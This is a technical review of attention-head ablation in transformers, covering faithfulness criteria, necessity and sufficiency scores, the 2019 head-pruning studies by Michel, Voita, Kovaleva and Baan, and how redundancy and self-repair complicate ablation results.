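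Deletion tests rest on the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. In these tests, an explanation fails if deleting the words it marks as important leaves the prediction unchanged. Jacovi and Goldberg describe comprehensiveness and sufficiency as the general form of such tests, developed by Yu and colleagues and DeYoung and colleagues. But they say the linearity assumption has drawn justified criticism, and they don't necessarily endorse it. In "not bad", for instance, the effect of deleting "not" depends on whether "bad" is still there. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude only that highlighted text can be a faithful explanation under certain circumstances.

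### Degrees of faithfulness

Researchers had mostly used these tests to show that a method was not faithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg thought unproductive. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it leaves something out and will differ from the model on some inputs. Someone who looks hard enough will find such an input for almost any method. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed measuring how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular range of inputs, and asking whether that is enough to be useful. They left it to others to define the measure and decide how much faithfulness is enough.

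*Causal Abstraction*, a theoretical paper (first version 2023), takes up this proposal by treating an explanation as a simpler causal model and measuring how closely the network behaves like it under intervention. The user chooses which interventions to test, how to compare the resulting states and how to combine the comparisons into one number. In practice, researchers often use interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of cases in which patching part of a network with activations from another run changes the output as the explanation predicts. Asiaee (2026) lists it as a graded measure of faithfulness in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. Because the score depends on the interventions chosen, 0.9 on easy interventions may be weaker evidence than 0.7 on demanding ones.

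Jacovi and Goldberg attribute comprehensiveness and sufficiency to other researchers, and they present something close to invariance (equivalent models should receive the same explanation) as an assumption behind existing work. Their independence assumption concerns parts of the input, and they set no test for heads. Kadem and Zheng later credited them with more than this, writing that Jacovi and Goldberg defined faithfulness by all three criteria and assumed a model's components to be independent.

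### Necessity and sufficiency for a set of heads

The two scores can be carried over to heads by ablating heads instead of deleting words. Let $S$ be a set of heads and $m$ a number that represents the behaviour, such as the average logit difference. A researcher measures $m$ in the full model, in the model without $S$, with $S$ alone left intact, and with none of the heads left intact. The scores are

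$$\text{necessity}(S) = \frac{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{without } S)}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{none})}, \qquad \text{sufficiency}(S) = \frac{m(S \text{ alone}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{none})}$$

These have the same form as Carton and colleagues' adjusted scores, and high sufficiency again means that little is lost. The denominator is the part of the behaviour that depends on heads. With every head ablated, no information about the current prompt reaches the last position from earlier words, so any remaining preference does not come from reading them. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026) divides the loss by $m(\text{full})$ instead, so a necessity above 1 means that the model's decision has flipped. The two versions of necessity are equal when $m(\text{none})$ is zero.

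Now let $R$ be all the heads outside $S$. Ablating $S$ and leaving only $R$ intact are the same intervention, so $m(\text{without } S) = m(R \text{ alone})$. It follows that

$$1 - \text{sufficiency}(R) = \frac{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{none}) - m(R \text{ alone}) + m(\text{none})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{none})} = \text{necessity}(S)$$

The necessity of a set is therefore one minus the sufficiency of all the other heads, if the prompts, the measure and the type of ablation stay the same. A high necessity means that the other heads cannot produce the behaviour without $S$. It does not measure what $S$ can do without them, because $m(S \text{ alone})$ does not appear in the formula.

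For example, an imaginary model with only two heads, A and B, has a logit difference of 3.5, which falls to 0.5 when both heads are removed.

| How the heads work | Without A | A alone | Necessity of A | Sufficiency of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A adds 2.0 and B adds 1.0, independently | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B can only use information that A passes to it | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Either head can do the whole job | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 1 |

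When the contributions simply add up, necessity and sufficiency are equal. In general, the difference between them is

$$\text{sufficiency}(S) - \text{necessity}(S) = \frac{m(S \text{ alone}) + m(R \text{ alone}) - m(\text{full}) - m(\text{none})}{m(\text{full}) - m(\text{none})}$$

A negative difference means that $S$ and the other heads depend on each other, and a positive difference means that they can partly replace each other. Either score can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. For example, sufficiency exceeds 1 if the heads left out were suppressing the behaviour.

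Papers use several names for these measurements. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) test a circuit's completeness by reporting the sufficiency of everything outside it, with 0 as the best result. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls a similar test both necessity and completeness. By the identity above, a normalised score of 0.1 on such a test is a necessity of 0.9.

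### High necessity with low sufficiency

Real models can come close to the second row of the table. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) studied three models that answer questions about pictures, such as whether one object is to the left or right of another. They made a second version of each picture with the objects swapped, patched heads one at a time between the runs on the two versions, and ranked the heads by how much each patch restored the original answer. They then ablated the top heads by replacing their outputs with averages.

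In Ministral3-3B, ablating 7 of the 832 heads in the language part of the model removed more than 90% of the behaviour. Those 7 heads therefore had a necessity above 0.9, and the other 825 had a sufficiency below 0.1. But the 7 heads alone were not sufficient either. Across the three models, sufficiency rose above 0.5 only when 71–100% of the heads remained. Random rankings of the heads did not reproduce these results, so the choice of heads also mattered.

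Stöhr and colleagues conclude that the computation is spread across the model but depends strongly on a few heads. The evidence that it depends on those heads is good. The low sufficiency is harder to interpret, because ablating 825 heads probably also damages the model's basic ability to process the question, and many of those heads may contribute nothing specific to judging directions.

Studies of the connections between components have found the same pattern. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which calls this kind of test comprehensiveness, examined how four models represent whether something is alive. Altering the 20 most important connections left less than a tenth of the behaviour in each model, though the circuits sufficient to produce it were often large. *Query Circuits* (2025) reports that a circuit and everything outside it can both score low, because neither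 is self-sufficient. A low score for the rest of the model therefore doesn't mean that the circuit will score high.

### Why heads are not like words

The formulas apply to any set of heads, but the analogy with words is imperfect. Deleting a word changes the text but leaves the other words as they were, even if the model then processes them differently. Ablating a head changes the model itself, including the input to every later component. This complicates the meaning of "$S$ alone", because the later heads in $S$ are intact but lack whatever the heads outside $S$ would have supplied, so their outputs may be quite different from normal.

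*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) analyses a simple case in which one head is followed by a feed-forward part. Suppose, with single numbers in place of vectors, that the residual stream starts at 1, the head adds 2, and the feed-forward part adds the amount by which the stream then exceeds 2. The stream rises to 3 after the head, the feed-forward part adds 1, and the result is 4. Without the head, the stream stays at 1 and the feed-forward part adds nothing. Removing the head therefore lowers the result by 3, although the head added only 2. Removing only the feed-forward part lowers the result by 1. Removing both lowers it by 3, which is less than the sum of the separate effects, 4.

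*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) calls such a discrepancy a cross-interaction, defined as the effect of ablating two components together minus the sum of their separate effects. In the example it is −1. The numerator of the formula for sufficiency minus necessity is the cross-interaction between $S$ and all the other heads.

In GPT-2 small, the paper paired the heads that steer later heads away from the repeated name with earlier heads that help detect the repetition. In all 36 pairs, each head mattered less once the other was removed. Ablating one steering head also roughly halved the harm done by each of the two heads that work against the right answer.

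Ablating heads together can also have a larger effect than the sum of their individual effects. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examined eleven heads in GPT-2 small that supply the right name, some of them as backups for the others. Ablating them one at a time lowered the logit difference by a total of 0.67, from an intact value of 2.57, while ablating them together lowered it by 1.30. For a random set of the same size, the joint effect was about equal to the sum.

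Necessity and sufficiency remain well defined in all these cases, because they describe the effect of ablating a whole set at once. However, that effect cannot be inferred from the effects of ablating single heads. As Kadem and Zheng point out, if the effect of removing one component depends on whether another is present, its importance is not a property of that component alone. Adding up the separate effects of the eleven heads gives 26% of the logit difference, whereas ablating them together removes 51%.

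## The first head-ablation studies and what prompted them

The criteria of necessity and sufficiency suit head ablation well, but the experiments came before the criteria. Two groups removed heads from transformers in May 2019, six months before ERASER and eleven months before Jacovi and Goldberg's paper, to find out how many heads a model needs. Kadem and Zheng reverse this order in their review of January 2026. In their account, critics showed that attention weights were unreliable, Jacovi and Goldberg turned faithfulness into testable criteria, and Michel, Levy and Neubig then applied these ideas by removing heads.

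### How many heads a model needs

Transformers with many heads performed well, but it was unclear how much of this was due to the number of heads. Michel and colleagues investigated this question in two models that were already trained. One translated English into French, using an encoder to read the English sentence and a decoder to write the French one. Some of its heads attended within the English sentence, some attended within the French text written so far, and encoder-decoder heads let the decoder read from the English. Each of these three groups had six layers of 16 heads, for a total of 288. The other model was BERT, a text model from Google with 144 heads, which had been trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

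"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" first removed one head at a time from a translation model by setting that head's mask to zero, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. It measured translation quality in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with human translations. The intact model scored 36.05. Removing a head changed the score significantly for only 8 of the 96 encoder heads, and for four of those eight the score rose. The largest fall was 0.53. At the significance threshold used, 96 tests would produce about one significant change by chance.

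Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are "redundant given the rest of the model". The phrase "given the rest of the model" is important because ablating a single head cannot distinguish a head that does nothing from one that other heads can replace.

Next, they removed all the heads in a layer except one, again leaving the other layers intact, and reported the result for the best head in each layer. In BERT, accuracy fell by at most 0.96 percentage points, and no drop was statistically significant. The translation model's score also fell little for most layers, but it fell by 13.56 BLEU points, more than a third, when the last layer of encoder-decoder attention kept only one head.

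This experiment is closer to a test of sufficiency, but only within one layer. It shows that one head can often replace all the heads in its layer when every other layer still has all its heads. It doesn't show that a model could work with only one head in every layer.

A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Michel and colleagues made the same point and objected that they had used the test data to pick the best head. The published paper includes a version in which they picked the head on separate data. In that version, keeping one head made no significant difference in half of the translation model's layers and in all of BERT's, but the loss in the last encoder-decoder layer grew to 18.89 points.

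They also checked whether the same heads mattered on different texts. For translation, they compared news articles with Reddit comments, and for BERT they used two sets of sentence pairs from different sources. In both cases, the effects of removing each head had a correlation above 0.5 between the two datasets. A head's importance for a task was therefore partly stable across kinds of text, although a correlation of that size still allows many differences.

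### Choosing heads to remove together

Removing many heads at once requires an order in which to remove them, because there are far too many combinations to try. In a later article about the work, Michel and colleagues recount that they turned to the literature on pruning, which means removing parts of a trained network to make it smaller or faster. They wanted to estimate how much a model's loss $\mathcal{L}$, the error that training tries to reduce, would change on a text $x$ if they removed head $h$. Their estimate uses the slope of the loss with respect to the head's mask:

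$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left|\mathrm{Att}_h(x) \cdot \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_x$ stands for the average over texts. The second form follows because the mask multiplies the head's output. Suppose a head writes the vector (2, −1), and the gradient of the loss with respect to that vector is (−0.3, 0.1). Their product is −0.6 − 0.1 = −0.7, so the estimated increase in loss from removing the head is 0.7. One forward and one backward pass per text gives this estimate for every head at once, whereas testing the translation model's heads one by one takes 289 runs, including one with the model intact.

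Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial because without it, a head's helpful and harmful effects on different texts would cancel out. In a fully trained model, they should cancel almost completely, since training could otherwise lower the average loss further by scaling the head's output projection up or down. The score therefore measures how sensitive the model is to a head on individual texts, so a head that helps on half of them and harms on the other half can score highly.

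The estimate can also miss a head's importance because it uses only the slope at the intact model. If the loss on a text were $2(1-\xi_h)^2$, the slope at $\xi_h = 1$ would be zero, yet removing the head would raise the loss by 2.

Michel and colleagues removed heads in order of increasing $I_h$. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's, about 58 heads in each case, without a noticeable loss in performance. Performance fell sharply when they removed many more. On three other language tasks, BERT could lose 50–60% of its heads. The single-head results had looked more dramatic because more than nine in ten of the encoder's heads had no significant effect when removed alone.

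They also tried removing heads in order of their measured individual effects, which worked less well than ordering them by the gradient score. One possible reason is that most of those effects were tiny and partly noise. The individual effects also could not show which heads compensated for each other.

The translation model depended most on its encoder-decoder heads, which connect the two languages. It still scored around 30 BLEU with only 20% of the heads left in either the encoder's or the decoder's self-attention, but removing more than 60% of the encoder-decoder heads ruined the translations.

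In a smaller German–English model, Michel and colleagues repeated the pruning at different points during training. When they pruned after one or two passes through the training data, quality fell in proportion to the share of heads removed. From the tenth pass on, the model kept 85–90% of its score with up to 40% of its heads removed. So the distinction between important and dispensable heads develops during training.

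### Pruning with further training

Also in May 2019, Voita and colleagues asked how much translation quality depends on individual encoder heads and whether those heads have roles people can understand. Earlier studies had averaged the attention weights of all heads or looked only at the largest weights, which hid differences between heads. Voita's team used models that translated English into Russian, German or French and had 48 encoder heads each.

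They first ranked the heads by a relevance score, which starts from the logit of the model's preferred next word and divides it backwards among the parts of the network that contributed to it. A few heads in each layer scored much higher than the rest, and most of these had one of three roles:

- A positional head put its largest weight on the same neighbouring position, the word just before or just after, at least 90% of the time.
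- A syntactic head found a word's grammatical partner clearly more often than a rule that always picks the most common distance. In one English–Russian model, the best head for linking verbs to their objects was right 78% of the time, compared with 41% for the rule.
- In the first layer, one head pointed to the rarest words in the sentence.

To find out whether the remaining heads mattered, they gave each head a learned switch, or gate, $g_h$ and continued training with the objective

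$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h \big(1 - P(g_h = 0)\big)$$

During training, the gates vary at random, and the sum is the expected number of heads left open. Closing a head completely lowers the total loss if the translation loss rises by less than $\lambda$, so a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer heads. In the English–Russian model trained on the WMT dataset, Voita and colleagues closed 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 BLEU. In a model trained on film subtitles, they closed 44 and lost 0.25. A version with 17 heads still had heads performing every role they had identified, and the specialised heads were the last to be closed.

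It is tempting to read these numbers as ablation results, but the models that lost 38 or 44 heads are not the models Voita and colleagues started with. The encoder's other weights changed along with the gates. Write $\mathcal{L}(\theta, \xi)$ for the loss with weights $\theta$ and masks $\xi$, and $\xi^{-}$ for the masks with some heads removed. The two procedures measure

$$\text{ablation: } \mathcal{L}(\theta, \xi^{-}) - \mathcal{L}(\theta, 1), \qquad \text{pruning: } \min_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}(\theta', \xi^{-}) - \mathcal{L}(\theta, 1)$$

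The minimum covers all the weights that further training could reach, including the original ones, so with ideal training the second quantity cannot exceed the first. The difference between them is the damage that the rest of the model can learn to repair.

Suppose a translation model scores 30 BLEU and uses one head to link verbs with their objects. Removing that head lowers the score to 27. After further training, another head performs the same function, and the score returns to 29.9. The drop to 27 is the ablation result, and it helps to explain the original model's translations because it shows that the model depended on the head. The recovery to 29.9 is the pruning result, which shows only that a similar model can translate almost as well without that head.

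As the number of heads shrank, some positional heads began to track grammatical relations as well. Voita and colleagues kept the decoder's weights fixed to stop functions from moving there, but functions could still move within the encoder.

The pruned models did inherit something from the original. When Voita and colleagues pruned all three types of attention in the WMT model, leaving 5, 9 and 12 of the 48 heads in each type, it scored 28.90 BLEU, while a model trained from the start with the same heads scored 28.41. The relevance scores, computed on the unpruned model, were also higher for the same specialised heads. These results make it likely that the specialised heads mattered in the original model, but Voita and colleagues did not measure the effect of removing one of them from it.

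*MT Weekly Analyzing Self Attention* (2019), a commentary published within days of the paper, defended the extra training by arguing that removing even one head without it "would certainly break the model immediately", because the rest of the network would have adapted even to a head that produced only noise. Michel and colleagues' experiments from the same month contradict this. Their models usually worked about as well without a given head, with no retraining.

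Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, fitted gates to the attention heads of Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, keeping the original weights frozen. They fitted the gates twice, once with a slight pressure towards 1 (open) and once towards 0 (closed). They called a head facilitating if its gate stayed open both times, interfering if it closed both times, and irrelevant if it followed the pressure. On syntax questions, 25.6% of heads were facilitating and 63.0% were irrelevant. In mathematics, 52.6% were facilitating and 39.0% were irrelevant.

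These labels depended heavily on where the fitting started. Across ten random seeds, 84.0% of heads were facilitating or interfering at least once, but on the syntax questions no model had more than 1.5% of its heads facilitating every time. Nam and colleagues infer that the models contain several overlapping sets of heads that can each do the task. Freezing the weights prevents functions from moving during training, but a head's apparent importance still depends on which other heads are switched on.

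### Heads that look interpretable

Later in 2019, two groups started from a striking attention pattern and then asked whether removing the head that produced it would matter, which neither of the May 2019 studies had done. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, searched for heads that link words by meaning, using 473 sentences in which linguists had marked who or what takes part in an event or state. In "He was becoming agitated", for example, "he" is the person who has the emotion. Two of BERT's 144 heads gave unusually high weights to such links.

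Kovaleva and colleagues then took versions of BERT trained further for particular tasks, such as recognising paraphrases, and made all of a head's attention weights equal. Doing this to either of the two heads did not lower accuracy on any task, so they concluded that the further-trained models did not rely on this semantic information. That is reasonable for those tasks, but they had found the heads in the original BERT and tested them only in the further-trained versions, so the heads may still help the original model predict words. A head with uniform attention also still passes on information about the sentence.

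Disabling some heads improved performance, by up to 1.2 percentage points on the paraphrase task. Kovaleva and colleagues took this as evidence that BERT has more parameters than it needs. Some of that gain is probably due to chance, because it is the best of 144 results on the same data.

Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues took their question from the dispute over attention weights. In *Do Transformer Attention Heads Provide Transparency in Abstractive Summarization?* (July 2019), they cited Jain and Wallace's finding that different attention weights can give the same output, and asked what this meant for transformers that summarise news articles. They reported that some heads attended mainly to neighbouring words and others to nouns, punctuation or names, while one often picked out places. But these patterns did not hold for every article, and the heads specialised differently in a second model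 that differed only in its random starting weights.

They had not yet intervened on any head. For future work, they proposed adapting Jain and Wallace's search for alternative weights. They also suggested making the head that attended to places attend to people instead, and checking whether people then replaced places in the summary.

In November 2019, Baan, ter Hoeve and colleagues published ablations in *Understanding Multi-Head Attention in Abstractive Summarization*. Following Michel and colleagues, they added a mask to each head and switched the heads off one at a time. They compared summaries of 1,000 articles by ROUGE-1, which measures how many single words a summary shares with one written by a person. Switching off any ordinary head made no significant difference. The only exception, which they treated separately in a footnote, was a head that the model's designers had trained specially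 to copy words from the article.

Baan and colleagues concluded that researchers should be careful when using attention to make a summariser's behaviour transparent. Their experiment supports that advice, since a head's clear attention pattern did not predict that removing the head would have a measurable effect. They also made the stronger claim that heads, even interpretable ones, "do not affect model performance". Removing heads one at a time cannot establish this if several heads do similar work, which they thought likely.

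Their next experiment supports the idea that heads share work. Using Voita and colleagues' method, they pruned 34 of the 64 heads they were studying, and ROUGE-1 fell only from 38.76 to 38.67. They then removed heads one at a time from the pruned model and found six whose removal caused a significant drop. Most of the six attended strongly to neighbouring words. These heads may have become necessary because the heads that could replace them had been pruned, but the further training may also have changed what they do.

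ROUGE-1 is also an insensitive measure for a head that attends to places. The human summaries averaged 56 tokens, so a head could determine which town a summary mentions and barely change the score. The test that Baan and colleagues had proposed in July would have measured that effect directly. They pruned the head that attended to places, so the retrained model could work without it, but they did not report whether the model became worse at naming places.

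The pruned summariser resembled Voita and colleagues' translation models in keeping heads that attended to neighbouring words. All of its heads of this kind survived, and they made up almost half of those that remained. Their attention pattern is easy to describe but has little to do with summarising in particular.

### What prompted each study

The table puts the experiments on heads alongside the papers on attention and faithfulness, by the date each first appeared.

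| Date | Work | Intervention on transformer heads | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Jain and Wallace | None | Do attention weights explain predictions? |
| May 2019 | Voita and colleagues | Learned gates with further training | Which encoder heads matter, and what do they do? |
| May 2019 | Michel and colleagues | Outputs set to zero | What do many heads add? |
| June 2019 | Serrano and Smith | None | Do attention weights identify important inputs? |
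| July 2019 | Baan and colleagues | None, but proposed changing attention weights | Do heads make a summariser transparent? |
| August 2019 | Wiegreffe and Pinter | None | When can attention be an explanation? |
| August 2019 | Kovaleva and colleagues | Attention made uniform | What does BERT's attention encode, and is it needed? |
| November 2019 | Baan and colleagues | Outputs set to zero, and learned gates | Do heads make a summariser transparent? |
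| November 2019 | DeYoung and colleagues | None | How can faithfulness scores be made comparable? |
| April 2020 | Jacovi and Goldberg | None | What should faithfulness mean? |

Of the papers in the dispute over attention as explanation, only Jain and Wallace's appeared early enough to have prompted the two studies from May 2019, and neither study cites it. Michel and colleagues cite none of the papers in that dispute. They do cite pruning research going back to 1990, and they note that their gradient score is equivalent to one that Molchanov and colleagues published in 2017. They may still have read Jain and Wallace, but they describe another motive for the project. They wondered why many heads are better than one, and their first experiment was to remove some and see what happened.

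The conference reviewers also read the work by Michel and colleagues as a pruning paper, and none of them mentioned attention as an explanation. One wrote that few machine translation researchers would have thought of dropping heads after training, but that the idea was very familiar in pruning. According to the decision summary, the paper might lead to "similar pruning exercises".

Voita and colleagues came closer to the later concern with faithfulness, because they asked both whether heads had understandable roles and whether those heads mattered. But they don't cite Jain and Wallace either. They cite earlier analyses of attention in translation models and the work on removing individual weights from which they developed their gates. Kovaleva and colleagues cite both studies from May and other research on pruning, but they don't cite any of the papers in the dispute either.

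The dispute over attention prompted one of the first head-ablation studies, by Baan and colleagues, who took their question from Jain and Wallace and their ablation method from Michel and colleagues. Baan and colleagues' November paper also discusses faithfulness, but it draws on earlier definitions, not on ERASER, which appeared the same month. The formal criteria prompted none of the first ablation studies. Vig and colleagues had a different motive in 2020. They intervened on heads because probing, which tests what information can be read from a model's activations, shows only correlation.

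Kadem and Zheng are more convincing when they use the criteria to interpret the studies from May 2019. The criteria help with interpretation, but that is not evidence that the criteria prompted the experiments.

Their account of the results is also unreliable. They write that Michel and colleagues could remove 70–90% of BERT's heads with little loss, but the paper reports 40% on its main task and at most 60% on the others. They say Voita and colleagues ablated 48 heads one by one and sorted them by the damage, but the paper contains no such experiment. They also list positional heads among the least important in that study, although these heads had some of the highest relevance scores and were among the last to be pruned.

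In the early ablation studies, Voita et al. found that the heads with the clearest roles tended to be the important ones, while Kovaleva et al. and Baan et al. found clear patterns in some heads whose removal made no measurable difference. An interpretable pattern was therefore a reason to test a head, but the result of the test depended on the head, the task and whether other heads could compensate.

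## Necessity: what removing a head shows

If ablating a head damages a behaviour, the behaviour depended on that head, given the rest of the model. The amount of damage measures what the head adds to all the others on the prompts tested, compared with whatever replaced its output. It does not measure the head's share of the behaviour, because the effects of ablating heads one at a time need not sum to the effect of ablating them together.

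Removing some of a model's heads can do more damage than removing all of them. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* reports such a case in GPT-2 small, where heads were removed by replacing their outputs with outputs from sentences with no repeated name. Replacing the outputs of 26 heads that Wang and colleagues had linked to choosing the right name lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads account for the gap. They raised the logit difference by 1.44 when the 26 heads were intact, but lowered it by 1.08 once the outputs of those 26 had been replaced.

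Inferring that a head plays no role because removing it does no damage is much less reliable, as Michel and colleagues' results suggested. A model with only two heads can illustrate why.

### Two heads that do the same job

Suppose a model's score is $4 \times \max(a, b)$, where $a$ and $b$ represent two heads, and each equals 1 when its head is intact and 0 when it is removed. The intact model scores 4. Removing either head alone leaves the score at 4, because the other head is still intact, but removing both lowers it to 0. Anyone who tested the heads one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the entire score depends on the pair.

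The table compares this model with two others that also score 4 when intact and 0 with both heads removed. It lists how many points the model loses in each removal and each head's Shapley value, a kind of average contribution.

| Score | Without $a$ | Without $b$ | Without both | Shapley value of each head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 \times \max(a, b)$: either head is enough | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| $2a + 2b$: the heads contribute separately | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
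| $4 \times \min(a, b)$: both heads are needed | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

A head's Shapley value is how much the score rises when that head is added back, averaged over every order in which the heads can be added one at a time, starting from none. When either of two heads is enough, the one added first raises the score by 4 and the other by 0, so each gets an average of 2. Shapley values always add up to the whole score, so the redundant heads can't both get zero.

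But the Shapley values are the same in all three models, so they can't show whether two heads duplicate each other, work separately or depend on each other. Removing each head alone and then both together does distinguish the three cases. Exact Shapley values also require the score for every possible set of heads. GPT-2 small has about $2 \times 10^{43}$ such sets, so in practice a researcher can only sample them.

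A gradient can miss redundant heads too. The formula $4(a + b - ab)$ gives the same scores as $4 \times \max(a, b)$ when each head is either present or absent. Its slope with respect to $a$ is $4(1 - b)$, which is zero when $b$ is intact.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the redundant arrangement an OR gate and show that searching by removal recovers only part of it. If a search removes $a$ first, the score doesn't change, so the search discards $a$. Removing $b$ then lowers the score by 4 points, so the search keeps $b$. If it had started with $b$, it would have kept $a$ instead. Which head it keeps therefore depends on the order of the search. Copying either head from an intact run into a run without both would raise the score from 0 to 4, so a search that copied heads this way would find both.

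Real networks can behave similarly. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) trained ten small transformers to sort numbers, each with 16 heads and four feed-forward parts. Ye selected components with large gradients whose ablation alone did little damage. Removing one of them lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8.

The joint damage was 14 times the average single drop, which Ye describes as 14 times what the individual results predict. It is fairer to compare the joint damage with the sum of the single drops, which would be about 6 points for two components and 12 for four. The joint damage was still several times larger than that. The results also varied a great deal between networks. In one, the single removals raised accuracy by an average of 0.5 points, but the joint removal lowered it from 73% to zero. In another,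 the average single drop was 9 points and the joint drop was only 14.

Ye concludes that gradients overstate the importance of these components, since ablating them one at a time has so little effect. The joint ablations suggest instead that the large gradients were partly right and the single ablations were misleading.

### Overdetermination and preemption

The same problem is well known in the philosophy of causation. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) traces the logic of ablation to David Lewis's 1973 counterfactual theory, in which one event depends causally on another if the first would happen with the second and would not happen without it.

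In the standard counterexample, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken it on its own, so the breaking does not depend on either throw alone, yet it seems wrong to say that neither throw caused it. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it has the same structure as $4 \times \max(a, b)$.

Suppose instead that Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, though Billy's would have broken it without hers. This is preemption, and Mueller places the backup heads in GPT-2 small in this category. An explanation of how the intact model arrives at "Mary" can leave out a head that contributes only when others fail, but it must include both heads when two contribute at once.

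A researcher cannot distinguish the two cases by the removal scores alone, because $4 \times \max(a, b)$ fits both. The researcher also has to check whether $b$ already supplies the answer while $a$ is intact or starts doing so only after $a$ is removed.

When Mueller wrote, there were examples of preemption in large language models but none of simultaneous overdetermination. He noted that the effects of similar components usually add up, so each still has a measurable effect of its own. Ye's joint ablations do not settle whether overdetermination occurs, because the networks were small and some components may have become important only after others were removed.

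Mueller discusses another way an unchanged output can mislead. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because of ducking, but the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, ablating an early head in a model can change a later head considerably without changing the answer. An unchanged answer shows only that the ablation had no net effect on the output.

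### Self-repair

Researchers detect such reactions by comparing two measurements. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the right answer through the residual stream, with every later component held fixed. The total effect of ablating the head is the change in that logit when the later components respond freely. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

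$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

A year earlier, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues had measured this for whole attention layers in *The Hydra Effect* (2023). They used a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced a layer's attention output at the last token with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the model's original answer. They named the effect after the Greek mythical monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

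The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where later changes made up for about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the ablated layer accounted for 92% of the variation in compensation between prompts. The 92% measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss it restored.

Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads develop because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. But McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for self-repair.

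Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after ablating single heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. The repair was partial and varied widely. For some heads, the direct effect on a given word was a poor predictor of how much the ablation would harm the model's prediction, and sometimes the ablation improved it. So a researcher cannot correct an ablation result by adding back a standard percentage.

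Quite different processes can also produce the same amount of self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.3, so self-repair is 0.7. A later head may start to add 0.7 when the original head is removed. Or a later neuron may subtract 0.7 in response to the original head's output, and stop when that output is gone.

If there is a backup, the head was supplying the full 1.0 in the intact model, and the ablation understates its contribution. If a neuron was cancelling most of the head's output, the head's net contribution was only 0.3, and the ablation measured it correctly.

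Rushing and Nanda call the loss of such cancellation anti-erasure. They found that a few neurons can account for much of it. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron in a layer of 11,008 offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined.

Some self-repair requires no response from later heads or neurons at all. The rescaling before the last matrix divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that grows with the length of the stream's vector. Removing a head usually shortens that vector, so $S$ falls to a smaller value $S'$ and everything left in the stream counts for more. Rushing and Nanda write the resulting change, when no other component reacts, as

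$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

If the logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head changes the logit by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. A 2% change in scale therefore hides more than half of the head's contribution, so even heads in the last layer can appear to be repaired. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, although they treat this figure as rough.

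Rescaling matters less for the logit difference, because it raises both names' logits. If the intact difference is 3.5 and the head adds 0.5 to it, the same calculation gives a change of 0.02 × 3.5 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.44, which is close in size to the 0.5 the head adds.

More recent work suggests that cancellation between layers is common even without ablation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that layers add to the residual stream, averaging over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, neighbouring layers tended to write partly opposing vectors. Their average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exactly opposite ones. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's contribution, the next layer's correction changed with it.

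In those models, ablating heads in one layer probably also removes some of the next layer's correction. That would count as self-repair under Rushing and Nanda's definition, even though no other component had taken over the heads' function. But this effect cannot explain the backup heads in GPT-2 small, because GPT-2 was one of the two model families in which Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern.

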